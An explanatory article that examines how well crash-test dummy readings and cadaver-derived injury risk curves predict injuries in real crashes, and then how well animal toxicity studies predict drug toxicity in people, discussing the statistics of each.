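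Eppinger and colleagues fitted this curve to deflections measured on the 63 remaining bodies, without using matched dummy tests. They then applied it to the dummy, which is the step Kent and Patrie warned about. In 1991, Mertz and colleagues had instead compared Hybrid III readings with injuries to belted car occupants in similar crashes. Their curve puts the risk at 40 per cent for 2 inches of deflection (51 mm) and 95 per cent for 3 inches (76 mm), about twice what the 1999 curve gives. Belts concentrate the load on a narrow strip of the chest, which may explain part of the difference.

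The estimated risk also depends on the method used to fit the test data. Mertz and Weber's older method uses only two results from a set of tests: the lowest reading with an injury and the highest without one. Car manufacturers applied it to experiments on pigs and estimated a 5 per cent risk of severe chest injury when the breastbone of a dummy representing a three-year-old moved at 8 metres per second. Eppinger and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the same data and got nearly 15 per cent.

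Many researchers now use survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as how long patients live. It suits these experiments because a single test seldom reveals a body's tolerance, the load at which it would just be injured. If compressing a chest by 50 mm breaks ribs, the chest's tolerance was 50 mm or less, and if the ribs stay intact, it was more than 50 mm. Statisticians call such observations censored. Repeating the test with a heavier blow is a poor way to narrow the range, since the first blow may have weakened the body.

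Let F(x) be the proportion of people whose tolerance is x or less, and f(x) its probability density. An injured body tested at x contributes F(x) to the likelihood, and an uninjured one contributes 1 − F(x). If instruments recorded the exact load x at which a bone broke, that body contributes f(x) instead. Researchers multiply these terms together and use the F that makes the product largest as the injury risk curve.

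If every observation is censored and F has the logistic form, survival analysis is the same calculation as logistic regression. Unlike logistic regression, survival analysis can also use exact breaking points, and it lets researchers choose a distribution, such as the Weibull, that gives no risk at zero load. *Rib Cortical Bone Fracture Risk as a Function of Age* follows a standard twelve-step procedure in which researchers decide how each observation is censored straight after collecting the data. Its observations are exact because experimenters loaded rib bone samples from 58 donors until the samples broke.

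A good fit does not show that a curve will predict the results of new tests. *Assessment of Several THOR Thoracic Injury Criteria* (2020) points out that researchers had developed the proposed chest criteria for THOR from particular samples of bodies and had not validated them against independent data. The paper adds eight cadaver tests, with matching THOR tests, to provide such data.

### Correcting for death and age

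A donated body has no muscle tension or blood pressure, and its tissues have begun to break down. Laboratories can pressurise the heart and lungs before a test, but Kleinberger and colleagues list pressurisation among the factors that make cadaver results vary. Eppinger and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which live animals had 26 per cent fewer rib fractures than dead ones at the same chest deflection. Dissection reveals more broken ribs than X-rays do, so a donated body tends to get a worse injury grade than a living patient with the same fractures.

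Donors are also older than the typical driver. The bodies in the sled tests had an average age of 58, compared with about 30 for American drivers exposed to frontal crashes.

Eppinger and colleagues made one correction for all of this. They decided that a load giving donated bodies a 50 per cent risk of serious injury should count as a 25 per cent risk for living drivers. The effect is easy to see in the equations. Before the correction, their results for chest deflection amount to

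p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.614 − 0.0475D)),

which gives 59 per cent at 63 mm instead of 33 per cent. The constants 3.7124 and 2.614 differ by 1.098, which is the natural logarithm of 3. The correction therefore divides the odds of injury by three at every deflection. The evidence they cite supports a correction in this direction, but they do not derive the factor of three from it. They chose it by judgement and then checked whether the predicted injury rates looked reasonable beside crash records.

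This correction is also the same for a driver of 20 and a driver of 80. Newer curves often include age as a variable. *Female and Combined Male–Female Injury Risk Functions for the Anterior Pelvis* gives a Weibull curve for the risk that a lap belt will fracture a woman's pelvis:

p = 1 − exp[−(F / e^(9.577 − 0.017 × age))^2.121],

where F is the force in newtons. At 4,000 newtons, the risk works out at about 18 per cent for a woman of 30 and 56 per cent for a woman of 70. Researchers can read off the curve for whatever age they want to protect, though the estimate for young people is only as good as the supply of young donors. An age term also adjusts only for differences between donors, so it cannot correct for muscle tension, which all of them lacked.

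### The Head Injury Criterion

The US crash standard limits blows to the head using the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which is based on less direct evidence of the target harm than the chest limit is. In the 1950s, Gurdjian and colleagues at Wayne State University in Detroit relied on a clinical observation that 80 per cent of patients with concussion also had a linear skull fracture. They concluded that the load a skull can bear indicates the load a brain can bear, which allowed them to study brain injury using dead bodies.

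Experimenters got the first data by dropping embalmed heads forehead-first onto hard, flat surfaces. They treated a skull fracture as a sign of concussion. In 1960 Lissner and colleagues published the resulting relation between head acceleration and its duration, which became known as the Wayne State tolerance curve. It shows that a head can tolerate a high acceleration for a few milliseconds but only a lower one for longer. The final version, from 1963, also used data from animals, patients and volunteers. The volunteer data covered long, low accelerations that caused no apparent injury.

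Others then looked for a formula that fitted the curve. In 1971 Versace proposed one based on average acceleration, and NHTSA modified it to give

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 },

where a is the acceleration of the head in g, t is time in seconds, and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. In practice a computer tries every interval in the crash up to a maximum length. For each one it averages the acceleration, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the length of the interval, and the largest result is the HIC. A steady 60 g for 36 milliseconds gives 0.036 × 60^2.5, or about 1,004. Doubling the duration of a blow doubles its HIC, while doubling the acceleration multiplies it by 5.7.

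NHTSA originally set the HIC limit at 1,000, and from 1986 it capped the HIC interval at 36 milliseconds. In 1999 it proposed a limit of 700 over at most 15 milliseconds. Carmakers had pointed out that no skull in the original data had broken in a blow with a HIC interval longer than 13 milliseconds, and that volunteers restrained by air bags had exceeded 1,000 over longer intervals without a skull fracture or brain injury.

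The risk curve for HIC comes from 54 head impacts on donated bodies. The curve gives a 31 per cent probability of skull fracture at a HIC of 700 and 47 per cent at 1,000. The results overlap widely. For example, one skull broke at 450 and another stayed intact at 2,351.

None of this measures brain damage. Mueller notes that HIC rests largely on experiments that used skull fracture as an indicator of brain injury. By Gurdjian's own figure, one in five concussion patients had no skull fracture. Newman (1980), in *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing*, concluded that the whole concept was invalid because no general correlation between head motion and internal injury could be developed. HIC also leaves out rotation. NHTSA's *Biomechanics* describes a newer brain injury criterion, BrIC, which uses the head's rotational speed.

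### Two dummies compared with eight bodies

A response corridor shows only whether a dummy's curve falls inside or outside it. For a finer comparison, researchers can use ISO/TS 18571, a technical specification for scoring how closely two curves agree over time. The score runs from 0 to 1. How close the dummy's curve stays to the human one counts for 40 per cent, and timing, size and slope count for 20 per cent each. A score above 0.94 is excellent, 0.8 to 0.94 is good, 0.58 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is poor.

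*Comparative biofidelity of the Hybrid III and THOR 50th male ATDs* (2023) applied this score to sled tests that reproduced a US frontal crash test of a Toyota Camry. The experimenters used eight donated bodies, each close to the size of an average man, and three restraint conditions: a knee bolster (padding in front of the knees), a knee bolster with a steering-wheel air bag, and air bags for both the knees and the steering wheel. All subjects wore seat belts. Each dummy went through each condition twice.

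The Hybrid III matched the bodies slightly better than THOR when all the measurements were pooled. THOR's head response was more human, but the Hybrid III did better on the chest and legs. For chest deflection, the Hybrid III scored 0.598, just inside the fair range, and THOR scored 0.529, which is poor.

THOR accurately predicted how often the bodies had serious rib injuries, while the Hybrid III greatly underpredicted it. Both dummies underpredicted moderate neck injuries, which five of the eight bodies had. None of the bodies had skull or leg fractures, and the dummies generally predicted low risks for both regions. Nobody could check the brain injury predictions, because a dead body cannot show whether a living person would have been concussed.

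A dummy can respond less like a body than another dummy does and still predict injuries better, for several reasons. The experimenters measured deflection with bands outside the dummies' jackets to compare the chests on equal terms, so the scores include compression of the jacket as well as the ribs, whereas the injury predictions use the sensors inside. THOR also measures deflection at four points, and the Hybrid III only at one, in the centre. In the 63 cadaver tests that Eppinger and colleagues analysed, the largest deflection occurred at that central point only about a quarter of the time. Central deflection correctly identified the worse-injured of two bodies in 62.8 per cent of pairs, against 74.5 per cent for the largest deflection at any of five points. A risk curve based on matched tests can also correct for a consistent difference between dummy and body, which would lower a biofidelity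 score.

Eight bodies in one car interior at one crash severity are not enough to settle which dummy is better. Most of the differences in score were small, and nobody knows how large a difference has to be before it affects injury prediction. NHTSA (2019) used a broader set of tests and rated THOR's chest as excellent and the Hybrid III's as good. It also rated THOR well ahead on the head and neck, but gave both dummies the same overall grade for whole-body tests. THOR's accuracy on the chest may not extend to real crashes. *A Comparison of the Mid-Size Male THOR and Hybrid III ATDs* (O'Connor, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that THOR overpredicted chest injury at least fourfold compared with US crash records.

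### Scaling for children

Very few children's bodies are available for research. *Artificial Injury Criteria and Chaotic Dummy Responses* (Ward and Hoffman, 2007) counted only 11 tests on child cadavers, aged 2 to 13, and only four of those recorded data from the spine. Researchers cannot use children as volunteers in injury tests either. Limits for child dummies therefore rest mostly on scaling, in which engineers treat a child as a smaller adult made of different material.

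If two bodies have the same shape, the force needed to produce the same stress grows with the square of their length. Engineers then adjust for how stiff or strong the tissue is. For HIC, Kleinberger and colleagues multiply the adult limit by

m² / L^1.5,

where L is the length of the child's head relative to an adult's and m is the relative stiffness or strength of the material. For a one-year-old L is 0.821, but the answer depends mainly on m. If the child's tissue were as stiff as an adult's, an adult limit of 1,000 would become 1,344, so that a baby could supposedly withstand a harder blow than its parents. With m set to the relative stiffness of skull bone, 0.32, the limit is 138. NHTSA's 1998 proposal assumed instead that a baby's skull deforms mainly at the soft joints between its bones, and used the strength of tendons, 0.70, as a stand-in for those joints. This gave 659, which the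 agency rounded to 660.

The neck limits are based on tests with young pigs. In the 1980s, General Motors and Ford inflated air bags against the pigs, chosen because they were at a stage of development similar to a three-year-old child's, and repeated each test with a dummy of a three-year-old. The injuries to the pigs could then be compared with the forces measured in the dummy. In NHTSA's analysis, tension in the dummy's neck predicted the injuries best, and adding the bending moment did not improve the prediction. The agency included bending anyway, because engineering experience suggested that tension and bending both contribute to neck failure. It then scaled the bending limits from the three-year-old to the other dummies, including the adults. Ward and Hoffman, who consider the neck criterion the least reliable in the US standard, say that many of the child limits are scaled from adult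 values, but Kleinberger and colleagues describe scaling in both directions.

For the head, NHTSA switched in 1999 to a method proposed by the carmakers, which scales the head injury criterion (HIC) by the strength of brain tissue at different ages. Nobody had measured how that strength changes with age, so the method assumes that it changes in the same way as the strength of the Achilles tendon. This gave a limit of 390 for a one-year-old and 570 for a three-year-old, against 700 for an adult. NHTSA's own simplified computer models of the head had suggested 200 to 300 for a one-year-old and 300 to 400 for a three-year-old, but the agency called the results "approximately equivalent".

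## Do dummy readings match the injuries of people in real crashes?

Laboratory tests on cadavers link a dummy's readings to broken bones. Crash records can show whether the link holds for living people, and it holds fairly well for a car's overall rating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crashes cars into barriers and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. According to IIHS (2025), in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle, the driver of a model rated good in its original moderate overlap test is 46 per cent less likely to die than the driver of a model rated poor. Brumbelow, who works at IIHS, cites other studies in which frontal ratings correlate with the risk of death and with injuries to several parts of the body. Even among the best-rated cars, some readings from the Hybrid III's legs predict leg injuries in women drivers.

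These results are stronger evidence for the ratings than for the dummy readings, because a rating combines those readings with other measurements. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* describes a test in which a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h), and the rating also depends on how far the car's structure intrudes into the space around the driver. A cabin that keeps its shape may save the driver regardless of the chest reading, so a rating could predict survival even if one of its dummy readings did not.

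Brumbelow takes the correlation between ratings and deaths as limited evidence that what a few standard tests measure still matters in real crashes, even though those crashes vary in speed and angle and drivers vary in age and build. This makes that variation a less likely explanation when a particular reading fails to predict injury. The fault may well lie in the dummy or in what engineers chose to measure.

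### The chest

Drivers with a seat belt and air bag are more likely to be seriously injured in the chest than in most other parts of the body, and this risk has not fallen as crash-test scores have improved. Brumbelow estimates that drivers aged 60 or older in a good-rated car have about a 50 per cent risk of serious chest injury when the crash is about as severe as the test.

In 2022 Brumbelow, Jermakian and Arbelaez ran 35 offset crash tests with a THOR dummy in the driver's seat and compared its chest readings with what had happened to drivers in 57 real crashes of matching vehicles (Osth, 2023). Each additional 4 mm in THOR's largest chest deflection was associated with 48 per cent lower odds of serious injury, when it should have been associated with higher odds. Hybrid III deflection had some ability to predict moderate injuries, but not serious ones. The best single predictor was the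 peak tension in the upper part of the shoulder belt.

The size of the reversed effect is very uncertain because the sample was only 57 crashes and the team examined several measures. It is safer to conclude that THOR's deflection did not identify the cars in which drivers were badly hurt. The team suspected that THOR does not reproduce the benefit real drivers get when a belt and an air bag share the load. Signs of heavier air bag loading went with higher THOR deflections in the crash tests but with fewer injuries in real crashes.

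In a 2003 study by Kent, Patrie and Benson, cited by Brumbelow, the injury risk at a given chest deflection in the Hybrid III dummy depended on whether a belt alone or a belt and air bag had caused the deflection. This violates Prentice's condition, under which two restraints with the same reading should carry the same risk. Kent and Patrie had found no such difference for deflection measured on donated bodies, so the dummy may be the source of the problem. According to Euro NCAP's 2024 protocol for the THOR dummy, the injury risk data for THOR do not apply when the belt and air bag share the load, which is how front-seat restraints in modern cars are meant to work.

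Engineers had already seen a mismatch between dummy readings and injuries with seat belts that let out webbing once the tension reaches a limit. According to *The Utility of Hybrid III and THOR Chest Deflection* (2003), these belts reduced chest injuries in both crash records and cadaver tests. In dummy tests, chest deflection sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same, so a manufacturer relying on the dummy could have rejected a belt that protected people.

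### Too much predicted injury

Osth and colleagues at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology used computer simulation to cover more kinds of crash than anyone could afford to stage. They put a model of THOR in a generic car interior based on 14 vehicles and simulated 1,000 crashes, drawing the speed, angle, air bag size, belt force and other features at random from realistic distributions. For each crash they calculated injury risk using six proposed chest criteria. They compared the results with US records of 5,083 belted drivers in frontal crashes with air bags, 120 of whom had serious rib fractures.

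Crash researchers measure severity by the change in the car's speed during the impact. In the US records, a 40-year-old driver's risk of serious rib fractures reached 50 per cent at a change of 99 km/h. With the curve that NHTSA researchers had developed for THOR's largest chest deflection, the predicted risk reached 50 per cent at 56 km/h. With PCScore, the criterion Osth recommends, which combines the sums of the left and right deflections with the differences between them, the predicted risk reached 50 per cent at 78 km/h. Doctors may have missed many of the fractures in the recorded crashes. When the researchers assumed that 70 per cent of serious cases had gone unrecorded, the field figure fell to 64 km/h. Undercounting on that scale would explain most, but not all, of the gap between the field figure and the one for largest deflection.

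O'Connor and colleagues had found their fourfold overprediction of chest injury in physical tests of 20 vehicle models.

Osth and colleagues tried to correct the overprediction by lowering the risk curve for largest deflection. The new curve matched the average risk in the field but gave nearly every simulated crash a risk close to zero, and they advise against using it. Part of the problem is the dummy's chest, whose deflection rises steadily until the change in speed reaches about 60 km/h and then more slowly. A 40-year-old has a low risk of serious rib fractures below that speed, so the reading is least sensitive in the crashes that break younger drivers' ribs.

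Brumbelow also thinks rescaling the risk would not be enough. If a dummy overstated every driver's risk by the same factor, engineers could still use it to choose the safer of two cars, but they could not if its readings put the cars in the wrong order.

### Removing the dummy from the comparison

THOR predicted rib injuries well in the sled tests with eight donated bodies, yet it overpredicts injuries to drivers. The problem may therefore be how well donated bodies represent living people. Brumbelow examined this in two 2024 papers by comparing donated bodies directly with drivers.

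The first paper combines 113 cadaver sled tests chosen to resemble frontal crashes in modern cars. All the bodies wore a lap and shoulder belt with a peak tension below 6 kilonewtons, and nothing but an air bag struck the head or torso. About a third of the tests had neither an air bag nor a knee bolster, and about a quarter had both. The donors died at ages 39 to 92. The median number of broken ribs was five. Brumbelow modelled the odds of six or more, which occurred in 54 tests.

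Speed had a large effect: each additional 10 km/h multiplied the odds by 7.0 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 16). The odds for women were 6.6 times those for men (1.9 to 23). An air bag multiplied the odds by 0.10 (0.02 to 0.54) and a knee bolster by 0.13 (0.04 to 0.42). The fitted model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −6.639 + 0.195V + 1.889W − 2.337A − 2.012K,

where p is the probability of six or more broken ribs and V is the change in speed in km/h. W is 1 for a woman, A is 1 with an air bag and K is 1 with a knee bolster, and each is otherwise 0.

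For a man at 40 km/h with neither form of protection, the right-hand side is −6.639 + 7.8, or 1.161, which gives a probability of 76 per cent. Adding both brings it down to −3.188, or 4 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures for 40 km/h:

| Restraint, in addition to the belt | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76% | 95% |
| Knee bolster | 30% | 74% |
| Air bag | 24% | 67% |
| Both | 4% | 21% |

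In this model, an air bag and knee bolster together offset about 22 km/h. But the confidence intervals are wide, and much of the equipment was unlike anything in a production car. Some air bags were foam stand-ins, and some knee bolsters were steel plates already touching the knees. Brumbelow treats the results as a broad guide to which restraints help, not a precise estimate of how much they help.

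The tests also show why engineers should not simply replace chest deflection with shoulder-belt tension, the best predictor in the field study. A manufacturer judged on that tension alone would get no credit for a better knee bolster. Knee bolsters greatly reduced the odds of broken ribs, but they did not reduce peak tension (the estimate was a rise of 260 newtons, which was not statistically significant). Air bags reduced it by an estimated 535 newtons. Brumbelow suggests that a knee bolster makes the torso pitch forward, which loads the upper belt more and the lower belt less.

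### Counting broken ribs in the living and the dead

To compare these bodies with drivers, researchers have to count injuries the same way in both groups. Three broken ribs are classed as a serious (grade 3) injury, but X-rays miss fractures that dissection reveals, so three in a hospital file usually mean more damage than three in an autopsy report.

Brumbelow cites Crandall and colleagues (2000), who had radiologists look for fractures in donated bodies and then compared the results with autopsies. The radiologists detected 44 per cent of the fractures in bodies tested with a belt alone and 24 per cent in those with a belt and air bag. At those rates, three fractures seen on an X-ray correspond to roughly 6 to 12 at autopsy. Brumbelow uses nine fractures at autopsy, which Trosseille and colleagues had reported as the best match for a clinical grade of 3. Crandall and colleagues warned that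 the number of missed fractures varies so much that any single adjustment would give many individuals the wrong grade.

Even with the threshold for serious injury set at nine broken ribs, dead bodies tested with an air bag and knee bolster had serious injuries more often than drivers of similar age in crashes of similar severity. Brumbelow offers several possible reasons. Dead bodies move and deform differently from living ones, many sled tests imitate a full-width crash into a rigid wall (which stops a car more abruptly than most real crashes do), and production restraints may work better than laboratory versions. The data are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

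The apparent effect of age also depends on the threshold. Older bodies were no more likely than younger ones to have six or more broken ribs, but they were more likely to have nine or more. In crash records, age is a well-established risk factor for serious chest injury. The pattern may be weaker in cadavers because younger donors had weaker bones than most drivers their age. Someone who dies at 50 was probably less healthy than most 50-year-olds, and some fatal illnesses may weaken bone, whereas someone who dies at 85 is more typical of people that age.

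### Where the ribs break

A count of broken ribs does not show how the load reached them. In the second paper, Brumbelow compared fracture locations in 86 of these cadaver tests with those in 121 drivers from US crash records. The drivers were at least 50 years old and wore seat belts. Each had an air bag deploy and broke at least one rib in a straight frontal crash with moderate or greater overlap.

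More than two-thirds of the drivers' broken ribs were on the inboard side of the chest, nearer the middle of the car, compared with less than half in the cadaver tests. The drivers' fractures were also lower on the chest. Cadavers restrained by a belt and knee bolster without an air bag matched the drivers least. About half of their broken ribs were among the top three pairs, compared with about a quarter in real crashes. Cadavers with an air bag and no knee bolster matched the drivers most closely, even though the drivers' cars had knee bolsters.

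Brumbelow's explanation is that drivers' hips slide forward more than those of donated bodies, while their shoulders pitch forward less. Drivers often see a crash coming, so they tense their muscles and brace against the steering wheel. In one set of tests at 48 km/h, the shoulders of donated bodies moved about 50 per cent further than those of living volunteers with tensed muscles. The drivers were also heavier, with a median body mass index of 28.7 against 21.8 for the donors. A lap belt tends to sit further from the pelvic bone in heavier people. Drivers who stretch their legs towards the brake pedal may also get less support from the knee bolster.

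This is a problem for dummies because engineers judge them against cadaver tests, and a dummy could match all of those tests and still load its chest in the wrong place in a real crash. NHTSA's whole-body comparison of THOR and the Hybrid III used four test conditions. The two that were straight frontal impacts had no air bag and a rigid knee bolster touching the knees, the combination that produced fractures least like those of real drivers. Of the 47 straight frontal tests behind NHTSA's risk curve for THOR's largest deflection, Brumbelow excluded 21 because their restraints did not resemble those in modern cars.

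X-rays of belted bodies miss fractures of the upper ribs more often than those of the lower ribs, which could make drivers' fractures look lower on the rib cage than they were. Fracture location is also a poor guide to severity, since bodies with both an air bag and a knee bolster had a fracture pattern similar to bodies with neither, despite a much lower risk. The paper cannot show which patterns of loading leave ribs intact, because there was no simple way to include uninjured drivers from crash records.

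### Women and older people

Cadaver data come mostly from old people and crash records mostly from younger ones. *Derivation of a Provisional, Age-dependent, AIS2+ Thoracic Risk Curve for the THOR50* (2015) combines the two sources to cover a wider range of ages, but differences between dead and living people could then be mistaken for effects of age. Osth speculates that the THOR dummy, developed from cadaver data, may represent older people better than younger ones. That would fit the simulations, because THOR's deflection is most sensitive at the lower speeds where older people's ribs begin to break. In the crash records that Osth and colleagues used for comparison, drivers aged 18 to 39 had a 50 per cent risk of serious chest injury at a speed change of 99 km/h, while those over 60 had the same risk at 70 km/h.

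In cadaver tests, women's bodies had much higher odds of six or more broken ribs than men's, but field studies have not found the same excess risk of chest injury among women drivers. The difference in the cadaver tests remained when Brumbelow excluded bodies lighter than 55 kg, though the odds ratio fell from 6.6 to 4.3. Women have lower bone density on average and lose it faster with age, so the donors may have had weaker bones than women who drive. Brumbelow had too little information about the bones of either group to tell. A risk curve based on these women's bodies could therefore overstate the danger to women drivers, while one based on men's bodies could understate it.

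NHTSA's *Interim Report to Congress on Crash Test Dummies* (2022) reports that, in similar impacts, women's risk of dying exceeded men's by 18.3 per cent in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, but by only 2.9 per cent in those from 2015 to 2020. The gap narrowed while regulators were still using older dummies. Because these figures cover deaths, they provide little evidence about injuries that people survive.

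No dummy in US frontal tests represents a woman of average size. The female dummy is a small version of the Hybrid III that weighs 49 kg and represents the 5th percentile, so about 95 per cent of women are larger. In the frontal test for NHTSA's star ratings, it sits in the passenger seat and the average-sized male dummy sits in the driver's seat. Standard No. 208 also requires tests with the small dummy in the driver's seat.

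Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, studied whiplash by testing the seats of two cars, a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, with dummies of an average woman and an average man. Crash records had already shown that these seats protected men and women differently. In rear impacts at 16 km/h, the two dummies responded noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that tests with a dummy of one sex cannot show how the other would respond. Two seats are too few to establish that the dummies can predict which sex a new seat will protect better.

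The US regulator NHTSA has been developing THOR-05F, a small female version of THOR. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) traces the project back to 2015. NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes by 2018, and NHTSA then tested their biofidelity, repeatability and durability. NHTSA improved the chest design between 2022 and 2024 and repeated the tests. In November 2025 it released the design documents, which let carmakers buy the dummy and try it out.

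THOR-05F did not become part of the safety standard when its design was released. Standard No. 208 continued to use the small Hybrid III, whose specification had been updated that January by the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation said in its announcement that it would consider using THOR-05F in tests after publishing a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that new-car testing with the dummy was not expected until 2027 or 2028.

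The THOR-05F's shape and response are based on women's bodies, and its sensors cover more kinds of injury than the Hybrid III's. But engineers also designed the male THOR to respond more like a person than the Hybrid III, and its chest deflection did not predict serious injuries in the field study. The THOR-05F's chest readings will need a similar comparison with injured and uninjured women in real crashes before they can count as evidence of how well a car protects women.

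## How well does toxicity in animals predict toxicity in people?

Toxicologists can check their surrogate against the real harm more directly than crash engineers can. Before a new medicine reaches patients, researchers give the same compound to animals and then to people, at known doses and with doctors watching for side effects. These paired records exist for thousands of drugs. Researchers have published comparisons since at least 1962, but they still disagree about whether finding no toxicity in animals is evidence that a drug is safe for people.

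### Scoring an animal test

A full comparison sorts drugs into four groups. In this invented example, researchers have tested 210 drugs for liver damage, and 21 (10 per cent) damage the liver in people.

| | Toxic in people | Not toxic in people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic in animals | 5 | 9 |
| Not toxic in animals | 16 | 180 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of drugs toxic in people that were also toxic in animals, here 5 out of 21, or 24 per cent. Specificity is the proportion of drugs harmless in people that were also harmless in animals, here 180 out of 189, or 95 per cent.

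The positive predictive value, the chance that a drug toxic in animals is also toxic in people, is 36 per cent (5 of 14 drugs). The negative predictive value, the chance that a drug harmless in animals is also harmless in people, is 92 per cent (180 of 196 drugs).

A likelihood ratio tells a researcher how far to revise the risk after seeing the animal result. The positive and negative ratios are

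LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) and LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity,

which come to 5 and 0.8 in the example. They multiply the odds of toxicity. A prior risk of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. A toxic result in animals raises the odds to 5 to 9, a risk of about 36 per cent, while a clean result lowers them to 0.8 to 9, or about 8 per cent. A ratio of 1 would leave the risk where it was. Some papers report the inverse of the negative ratio, here 1.25, which is the factor by which a clean result raises the odds that the drug is safe.

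The negative predictive value was 92 per cent, but 90 per cent of these drugs were harmless. Declaring every drug safe without animal tests would therefore have been right nearly as often.

### The 71 per cent figure

The most cited result comes from *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000). Twelve drug companies supplied data on 150 compounds that had caused 221 toxic effects in people during clinical development. To count, an effect had to be serious enough to end development, limit the dose, require monitoring of drug levels or restrict who could take the drug. Company clinicians and toxicologists then judged whether the animal studies had shown toxicity in the same organ.

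Of the toxic effects seen in people, 71 per cent had also appeared in at least one animal species. Non-rodents, mainly dogs, had shown 63 per cent of the effects, and rodents, mainly rats, had shown 43 per cent. Rodents added only 7 percentage points to the share found in non-rodents.

Agreement between animals and people was highest for effects on the blood (91 per cent), the gut (85 per cent) and the heart and circulation (80 per cent). Animal tests predicted only 17 of 31 liver effects and 5 of 14 skin effects. These misses were serious because companies abandoned the drug in more than half of the liver and skin cases.

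Olson and colleagues found no simple explanation for why animal studies missed some toxic effects in people. About 90 per cent of the animal studies that missed an effect had used doses high enough for toxicity to limit any further increase. Where researchers had compared metabolism, the animals usually produced the same main breakdown products as people.

The 71 per cent figure is a sensitivity. The study could not estimate specificity, which depends on how often animal tests raise false alarms, because the companies submitted only compounds that had harmed people. The matching of animal effects to human ones was also loose. Reviewers at a workshop on the data had to assume that any disturbance of the right organ system counted, so diarrhoea in a dog might be treated as a warning of nausea in a patient.

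Olson and colleagues stated these limits and wrote that they had not tried to assess how well animal data predict human toxicity. Defenders of animal research have nevertheless cited the study as proof that animal tests are predictive. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* (2009) is among the critiques of this use.

Agreement was also lower for effects that doctors discovered later. Animal studies had predicted 75 per cent of the effects first seen in phase I trials, the small early trials that test safety, but only 52 per cent of those first seen in the large phase III trials. Olson and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of toxicity that forced drugs off the market. Animal data had predicted 4 of 24 cases in one and 6 of 114 in the other. Many of those reactions were so rare that an animal study of ordinary size would probably have missed them.

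### Estimates that include specificity

*An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology* (Bailey, Thew and Balls, 2013) calculated likelihood ratios for 2,366 drugs, using data that a consultancy had extracted from public sources, including the scientific literature and the US database of reported side effects. The consultancy sorted effects into 436 categories, ranging from whole organ systems to particular heart-rhythm disturbances.

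The median positive likelihood ratio for dogs was about 28, so a toxic effect in dogs made the same effect much more likely in people. The ratios ranged from 4.7 to 549, and Bailey and colleagues concluded from this variation that a toxic result in dogs could not be considered particularly reliable. That seems too harsh, because even the lowest ratio would raise a 10 per cent risk to 34 per cent.

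Clean results were much less informative. The median inverse negative ratio was 1.11, so if earlier experience with similar drugs suggests a 70 per cent chance that a new one is safe, a clean result in dogs raises that to 72 per cent. Bailey and colleagues later studied rats, mice and rabbits in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology* (2014), and monkeys in 2015. A clean result raised the 70 per cent chance to an average of 74 per cent across all five species, and to 70.4 per cent in monkeys alone.

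A larger study with industry authors reported its results more favourably. In *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals*, Clark and Steger-Hartmann (2018) used a commercial database of regulatory documents to examine 3,290 approved drugs and formulations, with more than 1.6 million reports of adverse events in people and five animal species. They concluded that animal findings are generally predictive, with heart-rhythm disturbances in dogs among the clearest examples. But they found that the absence of an effect in animals did not predict safety in people well, which they said partly confirmed the work of Bailey and colleagues.

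*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) uses the largest dataset so far, covering 7,565 marketed and experimental drugs. It found 850 kinds of adverse event for which the same event in animals and people was associated more often than chance would explain. For conventional small-molecule drugs, the positive ratio was 21.5 for constipation and 16.1 for neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells. Ratios were low for vague labels such as "hepatotoxicity", which covers several kinds of liver damage and had a ratio of 2.2, compared with 322 for immune-mediated hepatitis.

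For clean results, most of Liu and Fan's inverse ratios for organ systems were close to 1, but some specific effects were exceptions. The inverse ratio for testicular atrophy, for instance, was above 3, so a clean animal study was fairly good evidence that the drug would not cause it in people.

The very large positive ratios should be treated with some caution. Nobody looks for every possible effect of every drug, so these studies mostly treat an effect as absent if the database has no record of it. Liu and Fan describe their counts of true negatives as estimates for this reason. When an effect is rare and specific, most drugs have no record of it in either species. Specificity is then close to 100 per cent, and a few matches can produce a huge ratio. For gut perforation in dogs, Liu and Fan found 127 matches and no false alarms, which makes the ratio infinite. Heavily studied drugs probably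 also have more effects on record in both animals and people, which could create some agreement without any shared biology.

### Does a clean result count as evidence of safety?

Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017) make the strongest claim that toxicity in animals predicts toxicity in people, in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*. For 182 drugs, they compared animal results with side effects in phase I trials, organ system by organ system. Sensitivity was 48 per cent and specificity 84 per cent. The positive predictive value was 43 per cent and the negative predictive value 86 per cent. They concluded from these results that an absence of toxicity in animals "strongly predicts a similar outcome in the clinic".

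Someone about to approve a first trial in people would naturally ask for a predictive value, because it gives the chance that volunteers will be unharmed. A speaker at a US National Academies workshop defended current practice on this basis. According to the proceedings, *Advancing Disease Modeling in Animal-Based Research in Support of Precision Medicine* (2018), the speaker cited the same study and said that when several species all show no toxicity, there is high confidence that the compound will be safe in people.

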